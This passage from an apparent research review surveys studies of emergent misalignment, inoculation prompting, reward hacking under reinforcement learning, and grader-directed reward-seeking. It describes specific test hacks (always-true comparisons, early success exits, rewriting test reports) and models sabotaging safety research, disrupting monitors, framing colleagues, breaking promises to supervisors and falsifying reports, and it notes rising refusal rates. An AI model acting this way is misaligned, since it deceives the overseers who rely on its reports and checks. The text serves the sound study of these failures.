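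Both features are present in every training example. If they are equally strong, gradient training makes each provide half of the increase. The score on any other subject therefore rises by 4, to −2, and the probability of a harmful answer is 12 per cent. For the model to misbehave only on medical questions, the medical feature would have to provide the whole increase. The sum of the squared changes would then be 8² = 64, compared with 4² + 4² = 32 for the equal split. If the general feature is twice as strong as the medical one, it provides four-fifths of the increase, and the probability of a harmful answer on other subjects rises to 60 per cent.

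The medical examples don't penalise the broad solution, but good examples from other domains would. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs with a special marker in the user's message and 6,000 secure ones without it. The model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and aligned ones when it was absent. Models can evidently learn a narrow condition when fitting the training data requires it.

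The calculation also fits the finding in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that models master the target task before they become misaligned. In the calculation, when the score on medical questions has risen by 6, the probability of a harmful answer is 50 per cent on those questions but still under 5 per cent on other subjects. In the paper, stopping training early avoided emergent misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the performance on the task.

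Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules for the size of each training step. Some schedules raised and lowered the step size in cycles. No run behaved clearly better on other subjects than another run with a similar or higher training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the loss fell. But they tried these schedules with only one model and dataset, and there may be a narrower solution that none of the schedules would find.

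### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, keep the example answers the same, and leave the request out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues first tried this on mathematics answers written in Spanish and all capital letters. Without the added request, GPT-4.1 learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to answer in English and often in capitals. When half the examples were in Spanish and half in French, adding an instruction to only the Spanish half produced a model that answered in French.

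Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can result from training on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it when the instruction was removed, possibly because it described only the broad trait.

The instruction has to describe the behaviour. With insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code worked, but a very similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The same procedure had a weaker effect with Alice, an assistant who wrote in capitals.

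Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In the calculation above, each harmful example pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the current probability of the harmful answer. Suppose an instruction raises the score from −6 to 0 before any training. The initial push falls from 0.998 to 0.5, and the score needs to rise by only 2 more. The instruction is a third feature present in every example, so each feature takes a third of the increase. When the instruction is removed after training, the score on other subjects is about −5.3, and harmful answers have a probability of about 0.5 per cent instead of 12.

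By the same logic, an assistant that adds a security hole because a user asked for one reveals little about its character. The logic doesn't depend on characters, though, because the calculation contains only features and weights.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on four other kinds of flawed data:

- programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test
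- restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambiance always went with a high score
- mathematics conversations in which the user was always right, which taught the model to agree
- persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit

In each setting, suitable instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour with little loss of the desired skill. With two of the four instructions tested, a Qwen 2 model solved more programming problems correctly after training than before, even though every training example was a hack. The model could still learn from these examples how to follow instructions and write valid code. Irrelevant instructions did much worse.

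If the explanation is right, instructions that already produce the behaviour before training should also protect best against learning it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 between the two effects. But none of the instructions made the Qwen 2 model hack before training, yet they still worked when used in training, and a worked example of a hack protected a Mixtral model well even though it also produced no hacking beforehand. The method can also be sensitive to a single word. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the habit of agreeing much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

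Developers also have to know what they want to prevent, and some instructions fail to produce the behaviour they name. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this often happened in its tests of emergent misalignment, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. Wichers and colleagues found signs that the protection weakens with longer training. Training with the instruction also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked.

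A more basic limit is that the model can still produce the behaviour. In the calculation, restoring the instruction on a non-medical question raises the probability of a harmful answer to about 79 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before training. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) call this effect in real models conditional misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a model whose inoculation prompts described a special quarantined environment. Its misalignment score was 0.21 under the normal prompt and 0.51 when a prompt mentioned quarantine. Mentioning a simulation or a sandbox, neither of which was the cue in training, also raised the score, to 0.43 and 0.38 respectively. Prompts saying that the model was not in the special environment often brought out the behaviour too.

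*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back a trained behaviour more strongly when it puts the model in an internal state close to the one it had in training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in the prompts' wording or meaning did. The result is correlational and covers only two behaviours in Qwen 2.5 models.

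### When reward hacking spreads

Misbehaviour can also spread when a model learns it through reinforcement learning instead of from example answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, the models first trained on factual text about reward hacks, then on programming tasks where those hacks were possible, and reliably learned to use them. At about the same point in training, the models began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety research.

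Anthropic's training methods and Claude's parameters aren't public, so Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 models and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. The programming tasks allowed three hacks. A program could make every comparison return "true", exit with a success code before the tests ran, or change the test report to "passed". In one version, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack anyway at most settings of the KL penalty.

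In another version, the models learned about the hacks from roughly 70,000 invented documents, and the prompt didn't mention them. The two Olmo models learned to hack, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses on four tests after each Olmo model had learned to hack. The two runs of each model differed only in their random seed.

| Run | Open questions from Betley and colleagues | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
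|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 |

Most of the misbehaviour occurred on one test, where the results varied greatly by chance. A general change of character should have affected the open questions too, but the rates there are low. The smaller model also became slightly more misaligned when it trained on the same tasks with the hacks disabled, so its increase is less clearly significant than the larger model's. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the invented documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't observed. Some of the final misbehaviour may therefore come from the documents rather than from rewarded hacking.

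Olmo models trained with a KL penalty still hacked, but their written reasoning unexpectedly described an honest attempt at the problem more often than it did without the penalty. This is possibly because the penalty applies to every token and most of the tokens are reasoning, so a model can keep the penalty low by leaving its reasoning alone and changing only the program at the end. Golechha and colleagues found more misalignment without a penalty, when the models reasoned openly about the hack. But the evidence for any effect on misalignment is weak. The comparison of reasoning covers only two pairs of runs, and when the prompt described the hacks, the smaller Olmo model's average misalignment was 4.0 per cent without a penalty and 4.3 per cent with one.

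Inoculation also worked less clearly here than it had for Anthropic. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model with six instructions. The runs whose instructions permitted or requested hacking had the highest rates of disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague.

Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons for the inconsistent results. The models may have memorised the three hacks as isolated tricks because there were so few. Open models may also associate hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, or have a weaker sense of themselves as the one doing it. The models described earlier that learned to exploit their graders through reinforcement learning alone also changed little outside such tasks. Rewarded hacking can therefore spread to other misbehaviour, but doesn't do so reliably.

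### Rewarding good behaviour in a few domains

At OpenAI, Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote difficult conversations that tested each trait in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for grading the replies. In one conversation, a user can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier in support of curcumin for Crohn's disease. The criteria reward the assistant for retracting the claim and for not inventing another citation.

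They replaced 5 per cent of a standard reinforcement-learning mixture with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained on the standard mixture with the same amount of computation. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also beat its baseline on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety, honesty, health advice and similar matters. Across all 53, its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average, with statistically significant improvements on 30 and significant declines on 3.

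Some of the training conversations resembled the evaluations, so Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained models on restricted data. A model whose conversations excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations. Another model had only health conversations in its 5 per cent and beat its baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Fourteen of these gains were significant, the score on one evaluation fell significantly, and the average gain was 11.3 points. On programming tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, the model's score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on Betley and colleagues' test of emergent misalignment rose from 0.840 to 0.877, which could easily be due to chance.

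The improvement depended more on what was rewarded than on what the conversations were about. The model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations. A model trained on the same conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions, did not improve significantly on any of them.

Part of the gain could have come from refusing more often, since refusing is the safe answer to many test questions. The trained model refused 23.9 per cent of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But among questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. On evaluations that used data from real conversations, the average gain was only 3.6 points, but the trained model did better on 14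 of 16, which makes it less likely that it had only learned to recognise artificial tests.

The model also gained 7.1 points on a software engineering benchmark and 4.7 on graduate-level science questions, so some of the improvement in honesty and safety may reflect a general increase in care or ability. The published error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, and the Olmo experiments show how much two runs can differ.

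The trained model's good behaviour was also harder to undo. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Prompts that encouraged careful advice helped both about equally. In another experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice. The trained model's score fell nearly as much as the comparison model's on one health test and by less on another. On the test from Betley and colleagues, the trained model's score fell by 0.08 and the comparison model's by 0.36. But the comparison model in this experiment had received none of the reinforcement learning, so any large amount of reinforcement learning might have given similar protection.

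### Whether alignment is a single trait

These gains could mean that one general trait controls most good behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for such a trait by comparing OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment evaluations. If such a trait existed, a model that did well on one evaluation should usually do well on the others.

The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. This is higher than chance would produce, since random shuffling gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029, but it is still very weak. Its square is about 0.01, so a model's rank on one evaluation typically accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in ranks on another.

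They also calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. It accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 per cent by chance. If about 50 evaluations all depended equally on one trait, a component of that size would imply an average correlation of about 0.27. The actual average is less than half that, so some evaluations must depend on the common factor much more than others, and some may even be negatively correlated with it. This pattern fits groups of related tendencies better than a single alignment trait. For example, a score for the beneficial traits correlated at 0.85 with a test of factual accuracy but at only 0.25, on average, with alignment evaluations.

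The weak correlations are compatible with the broad effects of training. The correlations come from models whose training differed in many ways, some of which may have improved honesty while making flattery worse, whereas the experiment tested the effect of a single change. Rewards for honesty and caution could move several separate tendencies in the same direction even if those tendencies usually vary independently.

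### Characters, shared directions and distance

On the character view, these results occur because training changes which person the assistant resembles. This accounts well for the odd cases, since old bird names suggest a writer from another century and unpopular tastes might suggest a contrarian. Jagadeesh and colleagues also cite experiments inside the network that support this view. Wang and colleagues (2025) found internal features that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening these features increased misbehaviour across many tasks. Dupré la Tour (2025) found that training on bad advice suppresses features for explaining and advising, and that restoring them can make a model behave well again.

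A simpler account explains the spread using only a shared direction in the model's internal activity. Soligo and colleagues found that training on different harmful datasets pushed models in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues later found that this depends on the data. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. For medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3 per cent.

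How far misalignment spreads depends partly on the format of the training examples. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Examples written as code caused less misalignment than the same content written as advice, by 52.5 per cent on average. If a model learns a malicious character from bad medical advice, it should arguably also learn it from the same advice inside a program.

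Li and colleagues propose that misbehaviour spreads more to prompts that are closer to the training data. Before training, they recorded the original model's internal activity for the training prompts and for 822 prompts from real users, then measured how far each user's prompt was from the centre of the training data. After training, the model gave worse answers to nearer prompts. The correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was close to zero for the original models, so the nearer prompts weren't already more likely to get bad answers. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer of the network with the best result.

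The calculation with two features would predict this result if a nearer prompt shares more features with the training examples. This result also fits the evidence on inoculation, where a prompt restores the behaviour by returning the model to a similar internal state.

Li and colleagues argue that the relation between bad answers and distance from the training data is also evidence against a general evil character. When they told untrained models to act evil, they found no consistent relation of this kind. However, individual models differed widely from the average. In Olmo, the correlation was nearly the same with the evil instruction (−0.66) as after training on insecure code (−0.65). In Gemma, it was 0.69 with the instruction and −0.84 after the training. The comparison is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but weaker evidence against a partial change, in which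 the assistant becomes more likely to act like a bad adviser in conversations that resemble its training.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, after narrow training, models tended to do worse on questions that the original base model had handled badly, with an average correlation of about 0.3 on their larger question sets. This would happen if narrow training partly undid the training that came after the base model and let older behaviour return. The model's internal activity on a question before narrow training predicted between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in scores afterwards.

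Some of what is inside a model stays the same when it becomes misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* extracted a direction for honesty from Llama 3.3 70B before the model was trained on financial advice. Adding this direction to the misaligned model raised honesty above its original level but only reduced misaligned answers from 40.7 per cent to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent, so dishonesty accounts for only part of the misalignment.

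Li and colleagues also added one or a few random tokens to the end of the questions from Betley and colleagues, which left the meaning almost unchanged. Across 200 such additions to each question, the average harmfulness of a model's answers varied by between 51 and 74 points on a 100-point scale. A stable character does not explain this variation, and distance from the training data predicted almost none of it. A direction fitted to each model's own harmful answers predicted it better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but researchers can fit that direction only after the training whose effects they want to predict.

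## Whether behaviour follows what a model believes is rewarded

If an assistant pursues reward, changing its beliefs about its grader should change its behaviour, even when the task and the user's wishes stay the same. An assistant that acts from habit or from character should mostly behave as it did before.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used further training to change what models believed their grader rewards. Telling the model in a prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognise the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

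### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model to predict the text of invented documents that treat a false claim as true. The documents here included news articles, company style guides and training manuals, and they described what various parties want from Python code. In one set, automated graders reward list comprehensions, which build a list in a single line, while OpenAI's leadership prefers explicit loops. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set of about 9,200 documents, then gave both copies the same programming tasks without mentioning anyone's preferences.

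Let f be a feature such as using comprehensions, and let R be the share of a copy's programs that have it. The grader gap is

R(grader prefers f, rival prefers the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, rival prefers f)

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

Instilling a single belief would not be enough to show that a model is trying to get a good grade. A model that starts writing comprehensions after learning that graders reward them may be doing so for the grade, but it may also have inferred that users like them, or simply use them more after processing thousands of documents about them. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that a fictional EU regulation required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour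 changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

The paired design deals with both problems. Each copy trains on as much text about comprehensions as about loops, so any general effect of the topic cancels out in the subtraction. The documents also give the rival the opposite preference, so a model can't please the rival by following the grader. However, the design doesn't correct for differences in recall, so if a model remembers claims about graders better than claims about leadership, the gap will tend to be positive.

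The documents never describe how AI models behave, because a model trained on such a description might simply imitate it. One model answered in German after training on statements that an assistant called Pangolin does so.

### A growing gap during one training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They came from a long reinforcement learning run that was part of the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities, and the checkpoints were saved before any safety training.

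The experiment covered graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional EU law. The documents concerned comprehensions, the choice between single and double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors or stop at once. These are largely matters of taste, so a model has little reason of its own to favour one side. With six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, the experiment required 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint. The researchers then tested each model on 14 evaluations that involved writing code.

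The gaps were measured in log-odds, where a rate p becomes log(p / (1 − p)), because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent can get only slightly closer to that limit. The average gap in the grader's favour grew over the run against all three rivals. In each case, the estimated probability that it was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first was above 99.9 per cent. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, although the one between users and EU law probably grew too (98 per cent probability).

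The increase was not uniform. The probability of an increase exceeded 95 per cent in 27 of the 42 comparisons that involve the grader (counting each evaluation separately for each rival) and in 6 of the 42 that do not. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the grader's gap against users probably shrank.

These probabilities account for chance variation in the programs each model wrote, but not for variation between fine-tuning runs. When the researchers repeated one fine-tuning run five times on a smaller model, the rate of comprehensions varied by at most 6 percentage points. But the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80 per cent, so fully independent runs might vary more. All four checkpoints also come from a single reinforcement learning run, and another run could give a different trend.

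### Honesty that depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about graders affect honesty. They wrote documents about situations in which a constraint prevents an AI agent from finishing its task. One copy of the model learned that graders reward finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its programming task. The table shows the share of about 300 runs in which it broke the promise.

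| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. The gap was again small early in the run and large late in the run.

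The individual rates don't show how often the original checkpoints would break a promise. Fine-tuning on either set of documents reduced the early checkpoint's rate well below its original level, probably because so much text about promises made honesty more salient. At the late checkpoint, the copy that learned that graders reward finished tasks broke its promise about as often as the original had, while the other copy became much more honest. This is what one would expect if the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

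Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended on what it believed graders preferred. When it believed they wanted honesty, it usually left the task unfinished. An honest model would have kept the promise in both conditions, and a model determined to finish the task would have broken it in both. The checkpoint's behaviour is close to Turner's original definition of a reward optimizer. But Turner's later predictions also require an interest in altering the reward signal, which the model did not show.

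### Checks on models with known aims

The grader gap is useful only if it reflects what a model is aiming at. To check this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. The version trained to please graders had a gap of 81 points for comprehensions when the rival was the user.

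The version trained to please users gave less convincing results, slightly favouring graders over users on three other evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to the unmodified model's preference for graders. Their explanation is plausible, because the training did move the gaps towards users. But it also means that a positive gap is poor evidence of a model's main aim, and that a change in the gap is more informative than its absolute size.

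Another check used two models that had learned to tamper with tests when Redwood Research trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. For comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. This difference matches the impression Redwood's researchers formed during training, when the gpt-oss model was quicker than Kimi K2.5 to learn to seek reward and reasoned about it more openly.

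A narrow habit of tampering with tests would not explain why these models also adopted the grader's supposed coding preferences, since the documents never mentioned tampering. Training on hackable tasks seems to have taught them something more general about graders. The increase also appeared on most of the other evaluations. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the test with the broken promise, where one of the three features rarely occurred and the estimates were very imprecise.

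Stating the preferences in the prompt changed the result for the o3 run. Both the early and late checkpoints favoured the grader, but which one favoured it more depended on which part of the prompt contained the preferences. In five further tests of this kind, the early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one on two, and they tied on the other.

Højmark and colleagues conclude that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't measure its growth, because later checkpoints reason more about the test. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would make its gaps smaller. However, their conclusion is based partly on the prompts not showing an increase that they expected and had found with documents, and a sceptic could reply that the two methods simply disagree. The document method also needed extensive adjustment before it worked reliably, so another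 group should replicate its results.

### What models write about graders

Models' written reasoning is a more direct but less reliable source of evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study of the same reinforcement learning run. It defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming became more common over the run, in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. In one test it rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

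Schoen and colleagues reported in 2025 that a narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model recognises a test of alignment, rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on alignment evaluations. The run included no alignment tasks, and this reasoning stayed at zero on capability tests.

The incentives in a test also affected how often the model wrote about being evaluated. In one quiz, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment, and its mentions of being evaluated increased as training progressed. They did not increase when scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment instead. A fixed habit of mentioning evaluations would probably have affected both versions.

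But a model can reason about graders without acting on it. In another test, the model could give a safety board false copies of its answers to a survey. Over the run, it wrote more about oversight and considered more theories of what would earn reward, but it showed misaligned behaviour about as often at the end as at the start. A model can also act without writing such reasoning. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of the two checkpoints' transcripts, and final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts therefore contained the action without the reasoning.

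OpenAI also compared the model at the end of this run with the released version of o3, which had received safety training. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The study did not establish whether the model had become honest for better reasons or had stopped writing its reasoning about oversight. On a programming task that was impossible to complete, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. On the quiz where a high score prevented deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

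Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of conversations in a sample from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of replies in a sample from ChatGPT. These figures include only reasoning that the models wrote out and that an automated monitor flagged.

The study found little sign of two other possible causes of misaligned behaviour. The model never adopted a malicious persona in its reasoning, and successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout the run. The model therefore probably didn't start paying more attention to graders because it was learning to cheat. This fits the argument that models come to think about graders more often because doing so helps on many tasks, even when the graders are mostly sound.

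### Signs of graders inside the network

Anthropic has searched its models' internal activity for awareness of graders and reported the results in system cards, which it publishes with new models. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs of such awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Some of these signs appeared where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

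The joint card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, similarly reports that Fable 5 internally represented environments that were easy to exploit differently from those that were not. This difference grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

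The representation therefore has a causal effect, but apparently a modest one. The card describes most of the awareness as a passive belief that grading would happen. Suppressing it mainly reduced superficial habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and did not greatly increase misaligned behaviour. Awareness of a grader also doesn't imply reward-seeking, since a model can expect a grade without trying to improve it.

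### How the habit view can answer

The most promising reply in defence of the habit view is that the o3 checkpoints rarely considered the other parties. When their written reasoning referred to the invented documents, it mentioned the grader's preference almost exclusively, and later checkpoints mentioned that preference more often. Such a model may be following the only preference it recalled rather than choosing its grader over its developers.

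On this account, reinforcement learning strengthened the model's association of programming tasks with tests and graders. When given a programming task, the model acts on whatever it has learned about tests and graders. This would be a drive that a particular context activates, as Turner expects, rather than a goal the model pursues everywhere.

Højmark and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. When asked directly, every checkpoint could usually name each party's preference, so later checkpoints had not simply learned the documents better. They also repeated the analysis using only responses whose reasoning correctly recalled at least one preference and got none wrong. The average gap still grew against all three rivals, with a probability of at least 99.7 per cent for each. But on ten of the 14 evaluations, this filter kept no more than 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's responses.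 A response could also pass the filter by recalling just one party's preference, so the results can't show what a model does when it recalls both.

Selective memory could itself result from a model's aim. The version of gpt-oss-120b that pleased OpenAI's leadership recalled the leadership's preference almost perfectly, but recalled the conflicting preference of EU law only 27 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained it only on the documents about EU law, its recall rose to 100 per cent. It could therefore learn the fact, but a competing preference from the party it served interfered with recall. This shows that an aim can distort memory in this way, but not that the o3 checkpoints' one-sided memory had the same cause.

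A model with only the association would still count as reward-seeking under Højmark and colleagues' definition, and they explicitly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain range of tasks. The remaining disagreement is about how general the tendency is, since the 14 evaluations all involve writing code. The test with the falsified report suggests that the tendency extends beyond coding, but one test is not much evidence for a goal that operates in every situation.

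The measurement also can't show why a model follows its grader. The gap could be the same whether the model values approval, uses it to avoid further modification, or is playing the stereotype of a reward-maximising AI. The results are therefore consistent with the character view, though that view did not predict that this character would become stronger over a run of capability training.

It is also unclear whether the tendency survives safety training, which may teach a model to give more weight to its users and developers. Unmodified gpt-oss-120b, a released model, also favoured graders, by 33 points. GPT-5.5, which has had safety training, clearly sided with the grader when the developer's part of the prompt described the conflict. When the user's message described it, the average gaps were only 17 points against users and 5 against OpenAI's leadership. A test of one model before and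 after safety training, using the document method, is still needed.

### Evidence that would decide

Højmark and colleagues suggest, but have not yet run, a direct test of the association with programming. It would compare graders with PEP 8, the official Python style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code as graders are. If the gap largely disappeared, the earlier results would mostly reflect the association with programming. If the gap remained, that explanation would be much weaker.

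Researchers could also test tasks far from programming, such as writing letters or giving medical advice, and require the model to infer the grader's preference. One set of documents could state that editors from a particular newspaper grade the model's letters, and a separate set could describe that newspaper's house style. A habit formed on programming tasks should have little effect here. A model that pursues reward should combine the two facts and adopt the house style, even if users prefer another. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have believed the documents or might not have remembered them while writing.

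One way to separate the possible motives would be for the documents to claim that grades no longer affect the model's training. A model that sought approval only to avoid modification would then have less reason to please its grader, while one that valued approval for its own sake would keep trying to. A model acting out of habit would also keep trying, so the test would mainly be useful for models that had already adapted to an unfamiliar grader outside programming.

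## How rules stop tracking their signal

A model that does whatever it believes its grader rewards follows the training signal closely, including the signal's mistakes. Other models depart from a correct signal. Users may notice the same fault in both, such as flattery or rigging a test, but developers have to repair each differently.

| What happens | What comes apart | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
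| The model faithfully follows a faulty signal | The signal and the designers' intention | A coding assistant rounds prices down because a wrong test requires it | Correct the grader, or stop training earlier |
| The model follows a proxy | The rule and the signal, wherever proxy and goal differ | The game agent that ran right and ignored the coin | Add training cases in which the proxy earns less than the goal |
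| The behaviour spreads | The condition that earned the reward and the conditions where the behaviour appears | A habit rewarded in one chat personality turns up in the others | Add examples from other conditions that show different behaviour |
| The behaviour outlasts the signal | Past and present feedback | Maze agents that still valued their first goal after training on a second | Train against the habit, or go back to an earlier model |
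| The model's own outputs teach the behaviour again | The new training data and the designers' intention | Example answers for a new model contain an old model's verbal tic | Filter or replace the data |

A model that follows a faulty signal is still tracking it. In the other four cases, the behaviour no longer follows the feedback that first produced it. Developers can often tell which has happened by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the original grader. If a flattering reply gets a high score, the grader is at fault, and more training will produce more flattery. If it gets a low score, the model has learned something other than what the grader rewards, and a more accurate grader won't help unless the training tasks also change.

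### How optimisation exposes a faulty reward

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In AI training, this effect is called overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure gets worse.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives two ordinary answers with probability 0.49 each and a strange one with probability 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent a spurious feature. If the strange answer scores 1 on this feature and the others score 0, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table applies the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, where a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

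| Policy | Probability of the strange answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light optimisation improves quality because it mostly moves probability from the worse ordinary answer to the better one. Heavier optimisation moves probability to the strange answer, which was at first too rare for its inflated score to have much effect.

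Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores. Some experiments used reinforcement learning, and others used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

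The true score typically rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true gain R closely followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

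Random grading errors don't explain why true quality falls as the measured score rises. Suppose the measured score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances V and N. The expected true gain is then V/(V + N) times the measured gain, so expected quality still rises with the score. If the variances are equal, it rises half as fast. For quality to fall, the errors have to be of another kind, such as large mistakes in grading the answers that score highest.

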